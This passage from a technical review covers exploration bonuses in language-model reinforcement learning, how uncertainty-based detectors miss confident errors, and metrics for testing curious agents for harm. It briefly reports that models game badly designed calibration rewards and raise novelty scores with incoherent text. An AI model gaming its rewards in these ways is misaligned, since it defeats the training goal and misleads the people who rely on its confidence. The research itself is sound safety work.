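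The simplest remedy is an entropy bonus, which rewards the model for spreading its probability over more tokens. *Can LLMs Guide Their Own Exploration?* (2025) tested one on a 4-billion-parameter model. On a broad knowledge test, the share of questions with at least one correct answer in 16 attempts rose from 81.2% to 88.6%, but single-attempt accuracy rose only from 37.2% to 37.8%. In another test, entropy kept rising after accuracy had levelled off. *Correlation-Aware Exploration for Long-Trace Reasoning* (2026) shows that too large an entropy bonus can leave a model choosing tokens uniformly at random. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026) objects to calling such methods "curiosity", because the model samples differently without improving any prediction about what it is investigating.

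*CDE* rewards particular answers instead. With $r$ as the reward for correctness, its total reward is

$$\tilde r = r + \omega_t \min\!\left(\frac{|r|}{\kappa},\ \alpha B\right),$$

where $\alpha$ scales the bonus, $\kappa$ sets the cap described earlier, and the weight $\omega_t$ falls during training. The schedule for $\omega_t$ mattered a great deal. Averaged over four maths benchmarks, accuracy was 48.2% without the bonus and also 48.2% with a constant weight. It reached 50.6% when the researchers kept the weight high at first and then removed the bonus abruptly.

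Gao, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Navigate the Unknown*, apply random network distillation (RND) to whole answers. Their method, first called i-MENTOR and later IMAGINE, pays the bonus only for wrong answers:

$$R^* = \frac{\gamma}{\gamma+n}\;\alpha\;\frac{e-e_{\min}}{e_{\max}-e_{\min}} \quad\text{if the answer is wrong, otherwise } 0$$

Here $e$ is the RND error for the question and answer together, and $e_{\min}$ and $e_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest errors in the batch. The first factor shrinks as $n$ grows during training. With the paper's settings, $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 40$, the largest possible bonus falls from 0.5 to 0.25 by $n = 40$.

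| Bonus | Model | Test | Accuracy without | Accuracy with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity (*CDE*) | Qwen3-4B | AIME 2024 | 20.8% | 23.3% |
| Perplexity (*CDE*) | Qwen3-4B | AIME 2025 | 21.0% | 23.5% |
| Disagreement of four critics (*CDE*) | Qwen3-4B | Four maths tests | 46.5% | 48.5% |
| RND on wrong answers (Gao and colleagues) | Qwen2.5-3B | GSM8K | 80.8% | 82.5% |
| RND on wrong answers (Gao and colleagues) | Qwen2.5-3B | Countdown-4 | 38.7% | 47.4% |

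AIME is a difficult school mathematics competition, GSM8K contains easier word problems, and Countdown-4 asks for an equation that combines four given numbers to reach a target. Gao and colleagues also report a 22% improvement on AIME 2024. This is a relative gain, from 30% to 36.7%, or two more problems out of 30.

The Countdown result is more convincing because adjusting the usual settings did not produce the same gain. Changing the sampling temperature, or penalising the model for moving away from its starting point, lowered accuracy. On an easier version of the task, RND on all answers raised accuracy from 67.1% to 69.4%. Restricting the bonus to wrong answers raised it to 70.7%, and adding the bonus after computing the advantage raised it to 71.3%. These last two gains are smaller than the spread between runs, which is about two points.

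Newer methods mostly change what counts as novel. *ExTra* (2026) measures novelty as the distance between numerical summaries of the answers, which requires no extra training. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) compares the model's internal representations of several answers to a question and gives a larger bonus, weighted by 0.1, to those pointing in an unusual direction. *CURIO* (2026) returns to prediction error, training a small world model to predict how the language model's representations will change. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) warns that a model can raise simple novelty scores by writing incoherent text, a form of the noisy-television problem.

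A novelty bonus isn't always needed. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) gave a search agent an extra 0.1 for retrieving a set of passages that no other attempt in the batch found. An agent trained on the task reward alone expanded its abilities more, although a hardware conflict stopped the bonus run at step 700 of 1,000.

### Where confident errors escape

In 2024, Farquhar and colleagues showed that semantic entropy can detect some of a model's false answers, even on new kinds of questions. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the method detects only confabulations, which are arbitrary, made-up answers that tend to change from one attempt to the next. An error the model repeats every time has a semantic entropy of zero.

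Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, separated these two kinds of error. They drew 15 extra answers to each question and called an error self-consistent if all 15 meant the same as the original wrong answer. They scored detectors by AUROC, the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one (0.5 for guessing).

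Across four models and two sets of questions, semantic entropy scored 0.82–0.92 on errors that varied and 0.36–0.54 on self-consistent ones. The low scores result partly from the researchers selecting those errors for their lack of variation. More worryingly, a detector based on token probabilities also did badly on them, scoring 0.46–0.63. Larger models made fewer errors that varied, but about as many self-consistent ones.

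Some confident errors occur even when the model has the relevant knowledge. *HACK* (2025) found that, on questions the models were able to answer correctly, 9–43% of their false answers came with high certainty.

Post-training, which follows a model's initial learning from text, seems to produce many of these errors. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked five pairs of models 22,267 factual questions. Each pair had one version from before post-training and one from after. They counted wrong answers whose tokens had an average probability of at least 0.95 (a perplexity of about 1.05 or less). These made up 0.2–0.5% of answers before post-training and 2.5–9.3% after. The AUROC of semantic entropy was 0.78 before post-training and 0.51 after.

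The results for reasoning models are less bleak. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested two Qwen3 models with reasoning mode on and off, which leaves the parameters unchanged. With reasoning on, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to agree in all ten comparisons. For the smaller model on one maths test, the chance of agreement rose from 38% to 51%. But reasoning also made errors rarer, and entropy over eight sampled answers still scored 0.83–0.88 on average across the eight models in the study.

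These scores are much better than the 0.51 that Huang and colleagues found, perhaps because Althoubi used maths and multiple-choice tests instead of questions about facts that are often obscure. The probability of the final answer was less reliable. In a formula combining six signals, a high probability counted in favour of the smaller Qwen3 model's answer when reasoning was off, but against it when reasoning was on. An alarm tuned in one mode could therefore give misleading warnings in the other. All these detection tests used open models with at most 32 billion parameters, so the figures may differ for the largest models.

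### What the bonus does to the warning

The available measurements suggest that ordinary training for correct answers makes a language model's uncertainty less useful as a warning, and that a bonus for uncertainty reduces this damage. One might have expected the bonus to do more harm than ordinary training, by making the model unsure of everything.

*CDE* tracked the perplexity of right and wrong answers during training. At first, right answers had lower perplexity, which is necessary for perplexity to work as a warning. This gap gradually disappeared under plain GRPO but lasted throughout training with the perplexity bonus. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, found a similar pattern with an entropy bonus on a 7-billion-parameter maths model. They tried bonus weights of −0.001, 0, 0.001 and 0.002. Higher weights made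 the model less overconfident and its probabilities better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

Rewarding confidence has the opposite risk. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) shows that training a model on its confidence, or on agreement among its answers, makes its likeliest answers even more likely, which reinforces errors when those answers are wrong. Training less on questions where the model is uncertain is also risky. *Why Semantic Entropy Fails* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) argues that methods that give less weight to questions with varied answers discard many of the questions that the model gets right on some attempts and wrong on others, which are the most useful for training.

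A bonus can improve the warning, as in this example of a GRPO group with four answers. One right answer is confident and the other unsure, and so are the two wrong answers. A right answer earns 1 and a wrong one −1. The bonus is 0.1 for a confident answer and 0.4 for an unsure one. The table shows the advantages if the designer adds the bonus to the reward for all answers, only for right ones or only for wrong ones.

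| Answer | No bonus | All answers | Right only | Wrong only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident and right | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.99 |
| Unsure and right | 1.00 | 1.14 | 1.13 | 0.99 |
| Confident and wrong | −1.00 | −1.14 | −1.00 | −1.16 |
| Unsure and wrong | −1.00 | −0.84 | −1.00 | −0.82 |

*CDE* gives every answer a bonus, including wrong ones. Because GRPO compares each answer with the group's average, the small bonus for a confident mistake works as an extra penalty. Training therefore pushes hardest against confident mistakes, which an alarm based on surprise would miss.

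If the model gets the bonus only for correct answers, improbable nonsense no longer earns a reward. But confident and unsure mistakes are then penalised equally, so the extra pressure against confident errors disappears. The bonus still favours unusual correct answers, which may raise the perplexity of correct answers and make them harder to tell from wrong ones. This should affect semantic entropy less, since different routes to the same final answer can still end up in one cluster.

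Giving the bonus only to wrong answers still discourages confident errors and treats all right answers alike, so it looks like the best option for the danger warning. Gao and colleagues restrict their bonus this way, but they base it on how unfamiliar an answer is to a separate network, not on how unsure the model is. They also add the bonus after computing the advantage, and they did not measure its effect on calibration (how well confidence matches accuracy).

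The difference is greatest on questions where every answer in the group is wrong. With no bonus, or a bonus only for right answers, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the question. If wrong answers also get the bonus, a group of two confident and two unsure mistakes has advantages of −1 for the confident ones and +1 for the unsure ones. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so even a very small bonus has this effect. *CDE*'s cap keeps the reward for a wrong answer negative, but the answer's advantage can still be positive. This may be one reason why removing the bonus late in training worked better than keeping it.

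No published study appears to have trained a model with an uncertainty bonus and then tested the same signal as an alarm on new questions. *CDE* comes closest, but it compares average perplexities within training batches. Averages can differ even when the individual scores overlap too much for a useful alarm. *CDE* also found that its critics disagreed more on unfamiliar test questions than on training questions, but it did not check whether that disagreement predicted wrong answers.

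### Keeping the warning separate

A designer can also train the warning directly, by having the model state a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1 with each answer. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) introduces a method of this kind called RLCR. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) writes its reward as

$$R = c - (q - c)^2,$$

where $c$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the model's answer has a 60% chance of being right, stating 0.6 earns 0.36 on average and stating 1 earns only 0.20, so it pays to report the true chance. RLCR improved calibration without lowering accuracy. But calibration error often stayed high on unfamiliar kinds of questions, and a model could still state high confidence in several contradictory answers.

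*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) found that models exploited badly designed versions of such a reward and lost accuracy, mainly on harder questions. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, prove that improving accuracy and improving calibration can require conflicting changes to a model's parameters. Their method, which trains the two separately, matched GRPO's accuracy with much less overconfidence.

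The warning can also come from a second model that was never trained with the bonus. Tan and colleagues found that when a Qwen model made a self-consistent error, a larger Llama model consistently made the same error in only 9.6% of cases. They trained a small classifier on the second model's internal activity as it read the first model's answer, then combined its score with the score from a similar classifier on the first model. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model answering science questions, this raised the AUROC on self-consistent errors from 0.79 to 0.87.

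## Testing an agent that both seeks and fears surprise

An agent with a curiosity bonus and a danger warning can score well on a test for the wrong reasons. It may avoid every accident because it never leaves one corridor, or explore a whole house safely because nothing in the house is dangerous. A designer can check for this by separately varying three properties of the test situations: whether they are familiar, whether they can do harm, and whether their outcomes are random.

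### Eight situations

| Situation | Example | Sound response | Wrong response and likely fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| New, harmless, predictable | Unvisited room | Enters carefully, learns the room, moves on | Stays out for good: the warning responds to novelty alone |
| New, harmless, random | Television static | Looks briefly, then leaves | Keeps watching: the bonus pays for chance |
| New, harmful, predictable | Stairwell | Stops short, then asks or learns from a safe distance | Drives in: the bonus outweighs the warning |
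| New, harmful, random | Stairwell with a wet landing | Keeps a wider margin than on a dry landing | Keeps the same margin: the warning ignores random scatter |
| Familiar, harmless, predictable | Corridor | Passes through without bonus or alarm | Stops or lingers: the alarm threshold is too low, or the bonus has not faded |
| Familiar, harmless, random | The same television months later | Ignores it | Raises an alarm: the warning counts noise that cannot hurt |
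| Familiar, harmful, predictable | Hot stove | Keeps away | Touches it: the agent has no measure of harm besides surprise |
| Familiar, harmful, random | Wet landing it has often crossed | Slows down or takes another route | Grows careless with practice: the warning fades as the agent learns |

A fair test must give the agent a way to tell a new hazard from a new harmless place, such as a visible drop or a mentor to ask. If the agent can't tell them apart, it should be equally cautious in both.

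The test itself has five steps:

1. Train the agent in the four familiar situations until its prediction errors stop falling, and keep the four new ones out of training. It can meet the familiar hazards in a simulator.
2. Save a copy of the trained agent and start every test from that copy, because a place is new only once.
3. Change one property at a time. Keep the layout and the task reward the same, and vary the colours so that red does not always mean danger.
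4. Record the first encounter and the hundredth, since a fading alarm shows up only with repetition.
5. Repeat the test with the bonus off, with the warning off, and with both off. If the agent enters the stairwell only when the bonus is on, the bonus is too strong. If it also enters with the bonus off and the warning on, the warning is at fault.

*NovGrid* (2022), a grid world for studying how agents respond to sudden changes, compares a trained agent with a random one immediately after a change, before the trained agent can adapt. The random agent is a useful baseline for the new situations.

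The order of the situations can also matter if the agent compares each prediction error with a moving average of recent ones, as Hu and colleagues' driving agent does. A stairwell might seem less unusual to such an agent after a long stretch of television static than after a quiet corridor, so the tester should try several orders.

### Ice, lava and three motives

In *From Curiosity to Competence*, Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu (2025) tested several kinds of curiosity in a grid with both randomness and danger. The agent starts in the upper right corner and must first get through a bottleneck of walls and lava. It can then reach a larger area by a short route across ice or by a longer, more reliable one. Lava ends the episode, and on ice the agent cannot control where it ends up. At each step it can move forward, turn left or turn right.

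The agent explored without any task reward, driven by one of three motives or a combination:

- Novelty rewards states the agent has rarely visited. The reward is the negative logarithm of a state's share of all visits, so a state with 1% of visits earns 4.6 and one with 10% earns 2.3.
- Information gain rewards actions that should change the agent's model of how the world works.
- Empowerment rewards control over what happens next.

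For a state $z$, empowerment is

$$\mathfrak{E}(z) = \max_{\omega} I(Z'; A \mid z),$$

where $A$ is the action, $Z'$ is the next state, and $\omega$ gives the probability of choosing each action. The mutual information $I$ measures how much the choice of action reveals about the next state. If three actions lead with certainty to three different states, empowerment is $\log_2 3 \approx 1.58$ bits. If all three lead to the same random mixture of states, it is zero.

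The simpler of the two agents, the tabular agent, knew its exact position and direction and counted the results of its actions. Mantiuk and colleagues ran it for 10,000 steps in each of five rounds. When rewarded only for information gain, it discovered the most states but often died, because it kept trying to predict the ice and slipped into the lava. When rewarded only for empowerment, it stayed in its starting state and never died. With the two rewards added, it explored most of the grid, avoided the ice once it recognised that it had no control there, and had a better ratio of discoveries to deaths.

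The empowerment agent may have stayed put because its model initially treats all outcomes as equally likely, so an untried place seems to offer no control. Empowerment does not always keep an agent in place. *A survey on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (2019) describes simulated prey that avoid death by maximising empowerment, but notes that in an unchanging world an agent stops moving once it finds the best state. *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2021) reports promising signs that a reward inspired by empowerment can also encourage exploration.

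Mantiuk and colleagues' second agent used Dreamer, a system that learns a model of the world from images. With empowerment alone, it explored the starting room but did not pass the bottleneck in a million steps. Combining empowerment with information gain helped less clearly than it had for the tabular agent. The paper does not give the number of Dreamer runs, and five rounds is a small sample even for the tabular agent.

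The researchers also trained the Dreamer agent in four simpler worlds, each either harmful or harmless and either predictable or random. They then tested it on a task in new layouts. Novelty and information-gain rewards worked best in the predictable worlds, while empowerment worked best in the random ones. In the harmless random world, the agent rewarded for information gain watched randomly moving walls and rarely reached the goal during training. Combined rewards generally did at least as well as single ones.

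These results do not show that empowerment is a general measure of harm. Lava ends the episode and the agent's control, so an agent that avoids losing control also avoids death. But a robot that burns itself on a stove or breaks a vase may still move as freely as before. A robot that relies on empowerment to detect harm could therefore do well in the lava grid and still fail the case where the harm is familiar and predictable.

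### The same number as a reward and as an alarm

Mantiuk and colleagues' Dreamer agent measures information gain by how far a new image shifts its beliefs about the current state, much like the hidden-state curiosity described earlier. Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues (2023), in *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models*, use the same quantity as an alarm in an earlier version of Dreamer. Let $q = p(z \mid h, x)$ be the model's beliefs given its memory $h$ and the new image $x$, and let $h_0$ be a blank memory. The alarm goes off when

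$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q\,\|\,p(z\mid h)\big) > D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q\,\|\,p(z\mid h_0)\big) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q\,\|\,p(z\mid h_0,x)\big).$$

The left side is the quantity Mantiuk and colleagues use as a reward. The right side measures how much the image helps a model without memory, and replaces a hand-tuned threshold.

In unchanged Atari games and simulated robot tasks, the false-alarm rate was at most 1%. When the researchers added lava to a small grid world, the alarm came an average of 0.11 steps after the change became visible. The underlying score was only moderately good at separating normal from changed situations, with an AUROC of 0.73.

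Exploring more widely beforehand can improve such an alarm. In another test, the researchers checked whether the alarm detected that the goal had been disabled. When the agent had always started on the left of a door during training, the alarm also flagged the unfamiliar back of the door, and detection accuracy was 0.49. Training from both sides raised it to 0.91. The researchers widened the agent's experience by changing its starting positions, so it is unclear whether a curiosity bonus would have the same benefit. Neither team used the surprise signal as both a reward and an alarm in the same agent.

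### Counting harm while the agent learns

A test of the finished agent misses the damage it did while learning. Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*, a benchmark of eight simulated robot tasks, therefore measure how far an agent's cost $C(t)$ exceeds the limit $d$ over the course of training, from $T_0$ to $T_1$:

$$\text{CumViol} = \frac{1}{d\,(T_1-T_0)}\int_{T_0}^{T_1}\max\big(C(t)-d,\,0\big)\,dt$$

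Suppose the limit is 25 and the cost is 75 for the first half of training and 5 for the second. The excess is 50 in the first half and 0 in the second, so it averages 25. This equals the limit, so the score is 1, although the trained agent is well within the limit.

In one CRAX task, a humanoid had to move forward without exceeding a speed limit. All four methods compared met the cost limit at the end of training, but three had exceeded it earlier, and the fourth barely learned the task. P3O, which learned fastest on average across the benchmark, also had the most violations on seven of the eight tasks.

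Tomilin and colleagues compute this score from evaluation runs. An agent may behave better during evaluation than when it explores, so a designer should also count harm during exploration. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (2026) reports the two separately. Several rival methods did more harm while collecting data on one or more tasks, which the paper attributes to unregulated optimism.

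The timing and severity of harm matter as well. *Kernel-Based Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports the point in training by which 90% of violations have happened. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) plots the running total of violations, which stayed at zero with a valid safety filter but not with an approximate one. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker, 2024) measures the longest unbroken run of harmful steps as a share of the episode. In its example, two paths have similar total costs, but one has eight harmful steps in a row and the other at most three. A severe harm, such as a fall down the stairs, may last only one time step, so the designer should also record the worst single event.

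An agent can also avoid harm by giving up, so harm has to be read alongside final task reward. In *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026) used a game in which the agent must find an invisible path and falls back to the start after a wrong step. When each wrong step carried a penalty of 1/128 of a point, agents without an exploration bonus stopped falling but never reached the goal. With one type of bonus, an agent with a high-capacity memory network fell about 7 times per episode and succeeded 63% of the time, while an agent with a more limited memory fell 14 times and succeeded 22% of the time.

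What counts as a false alarm or a missed failure depends on what the alarm is for. *NovPhy* (2023), a set of physical reasoning tasks, counts a detection as correct if the agent reports novelty only after the tasks have changed. By that standard, an alarm in a harmless new room is correct, but it is a false alarm if the signal is meant to warn of danger. A danger warning should also sound before the robot burns itself on a familiar stove, and if it doesn't, that is a missed failure.

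### Why one ratio can mislead

Mantiuk and colleagues divide the number of states discovered by the number of deaths. These invented agents show what the ratio leaves out:

| Agent | States discovered | Deaths | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Bold | 200 | 20 | 10 |
| Motionless | 1 | 0 | undefined |

If ten discoveries outweigh one death, both the cautious and the bold agent are worth running, and the bold one achieves more. But a designer who has only two robots cannot lose 20. The ratio of discoveries to deaths also depends on when the test stops. If the bold agent has already discovered everything and dies another 20 times, its ratio falls to 5 even if it is no more reckless than before.

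*Safe Stochastic Explorer* (2026) separately reports successes, safety violations and the number of states explored, but these numbers need to be read together. A run ends at the goal or at a violation, so a low number of explored states can mean either a quick success or an early accident.

### Changing the bonus weight

A designer should repeat all these measurements at several bonus weights. The results might look like this, again with invented numbers:

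| Bonus weight | Harmful events while learning | States discovered | Final task reward | False alarms in 50 safe runs | Missed failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 1 | none to miss |
| 0.01 | 4 | 120 | 70 | 3 | 1 of 4 |
| 0.03 | 10 | 190 | 90 | 6 | 2 of 10 |
| 0.1 | 60 | 200 | 40 | 20 | 15 of 60 |

Raising the weight from 0.03 to 0.1 adds 10 discoveries and 50 harmful events, and lowers the final reward. The choice between 0.01 and 0.03 depends on how serious the harm is. At a weight of 0, the agent never fails, so the test cannot show whether its alarm works. The designer can check this by also testing each alarm on the same set of recorded failures.

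Malegaonkar and colleagues also found that success rose and then fell as the weight increased. Raising the weight from 0.003 to 0.03 improved one network's success rate from 30% to 48%, but at 0.1, one short run with each of two networks ended with no success. These runs had no penalty for falling, and the results include only success rates, so they do not show how harm changes with the weight.

Changing the weight usually trades reward against harm. Mani and colleagues describe the aim of safe exploration as improving that trade-off, so that an agent gets more reward for the same total harm during learning. Two designs are therefore best compared across their whole range of weights.

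Each weight also needs enough training runs. Tomilin and colleagues trained every method 20 times and checked how the uncertainty shrank as they added runs. On average, the 95% confidence interval extended about 90% either side of the mean with two runs, 40% with three and 22% with five. On two tasks, the first three runs happened to give similar results, which made the interval narrower than with all 20.

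Testing for rare accidents requires many more runs. After five runs without an accident, the chance of one per run could still be as high as 45% at the 95% confidence level. Showing that the chance is below 1% at the same confidence level takes about 300 accident-free runs.
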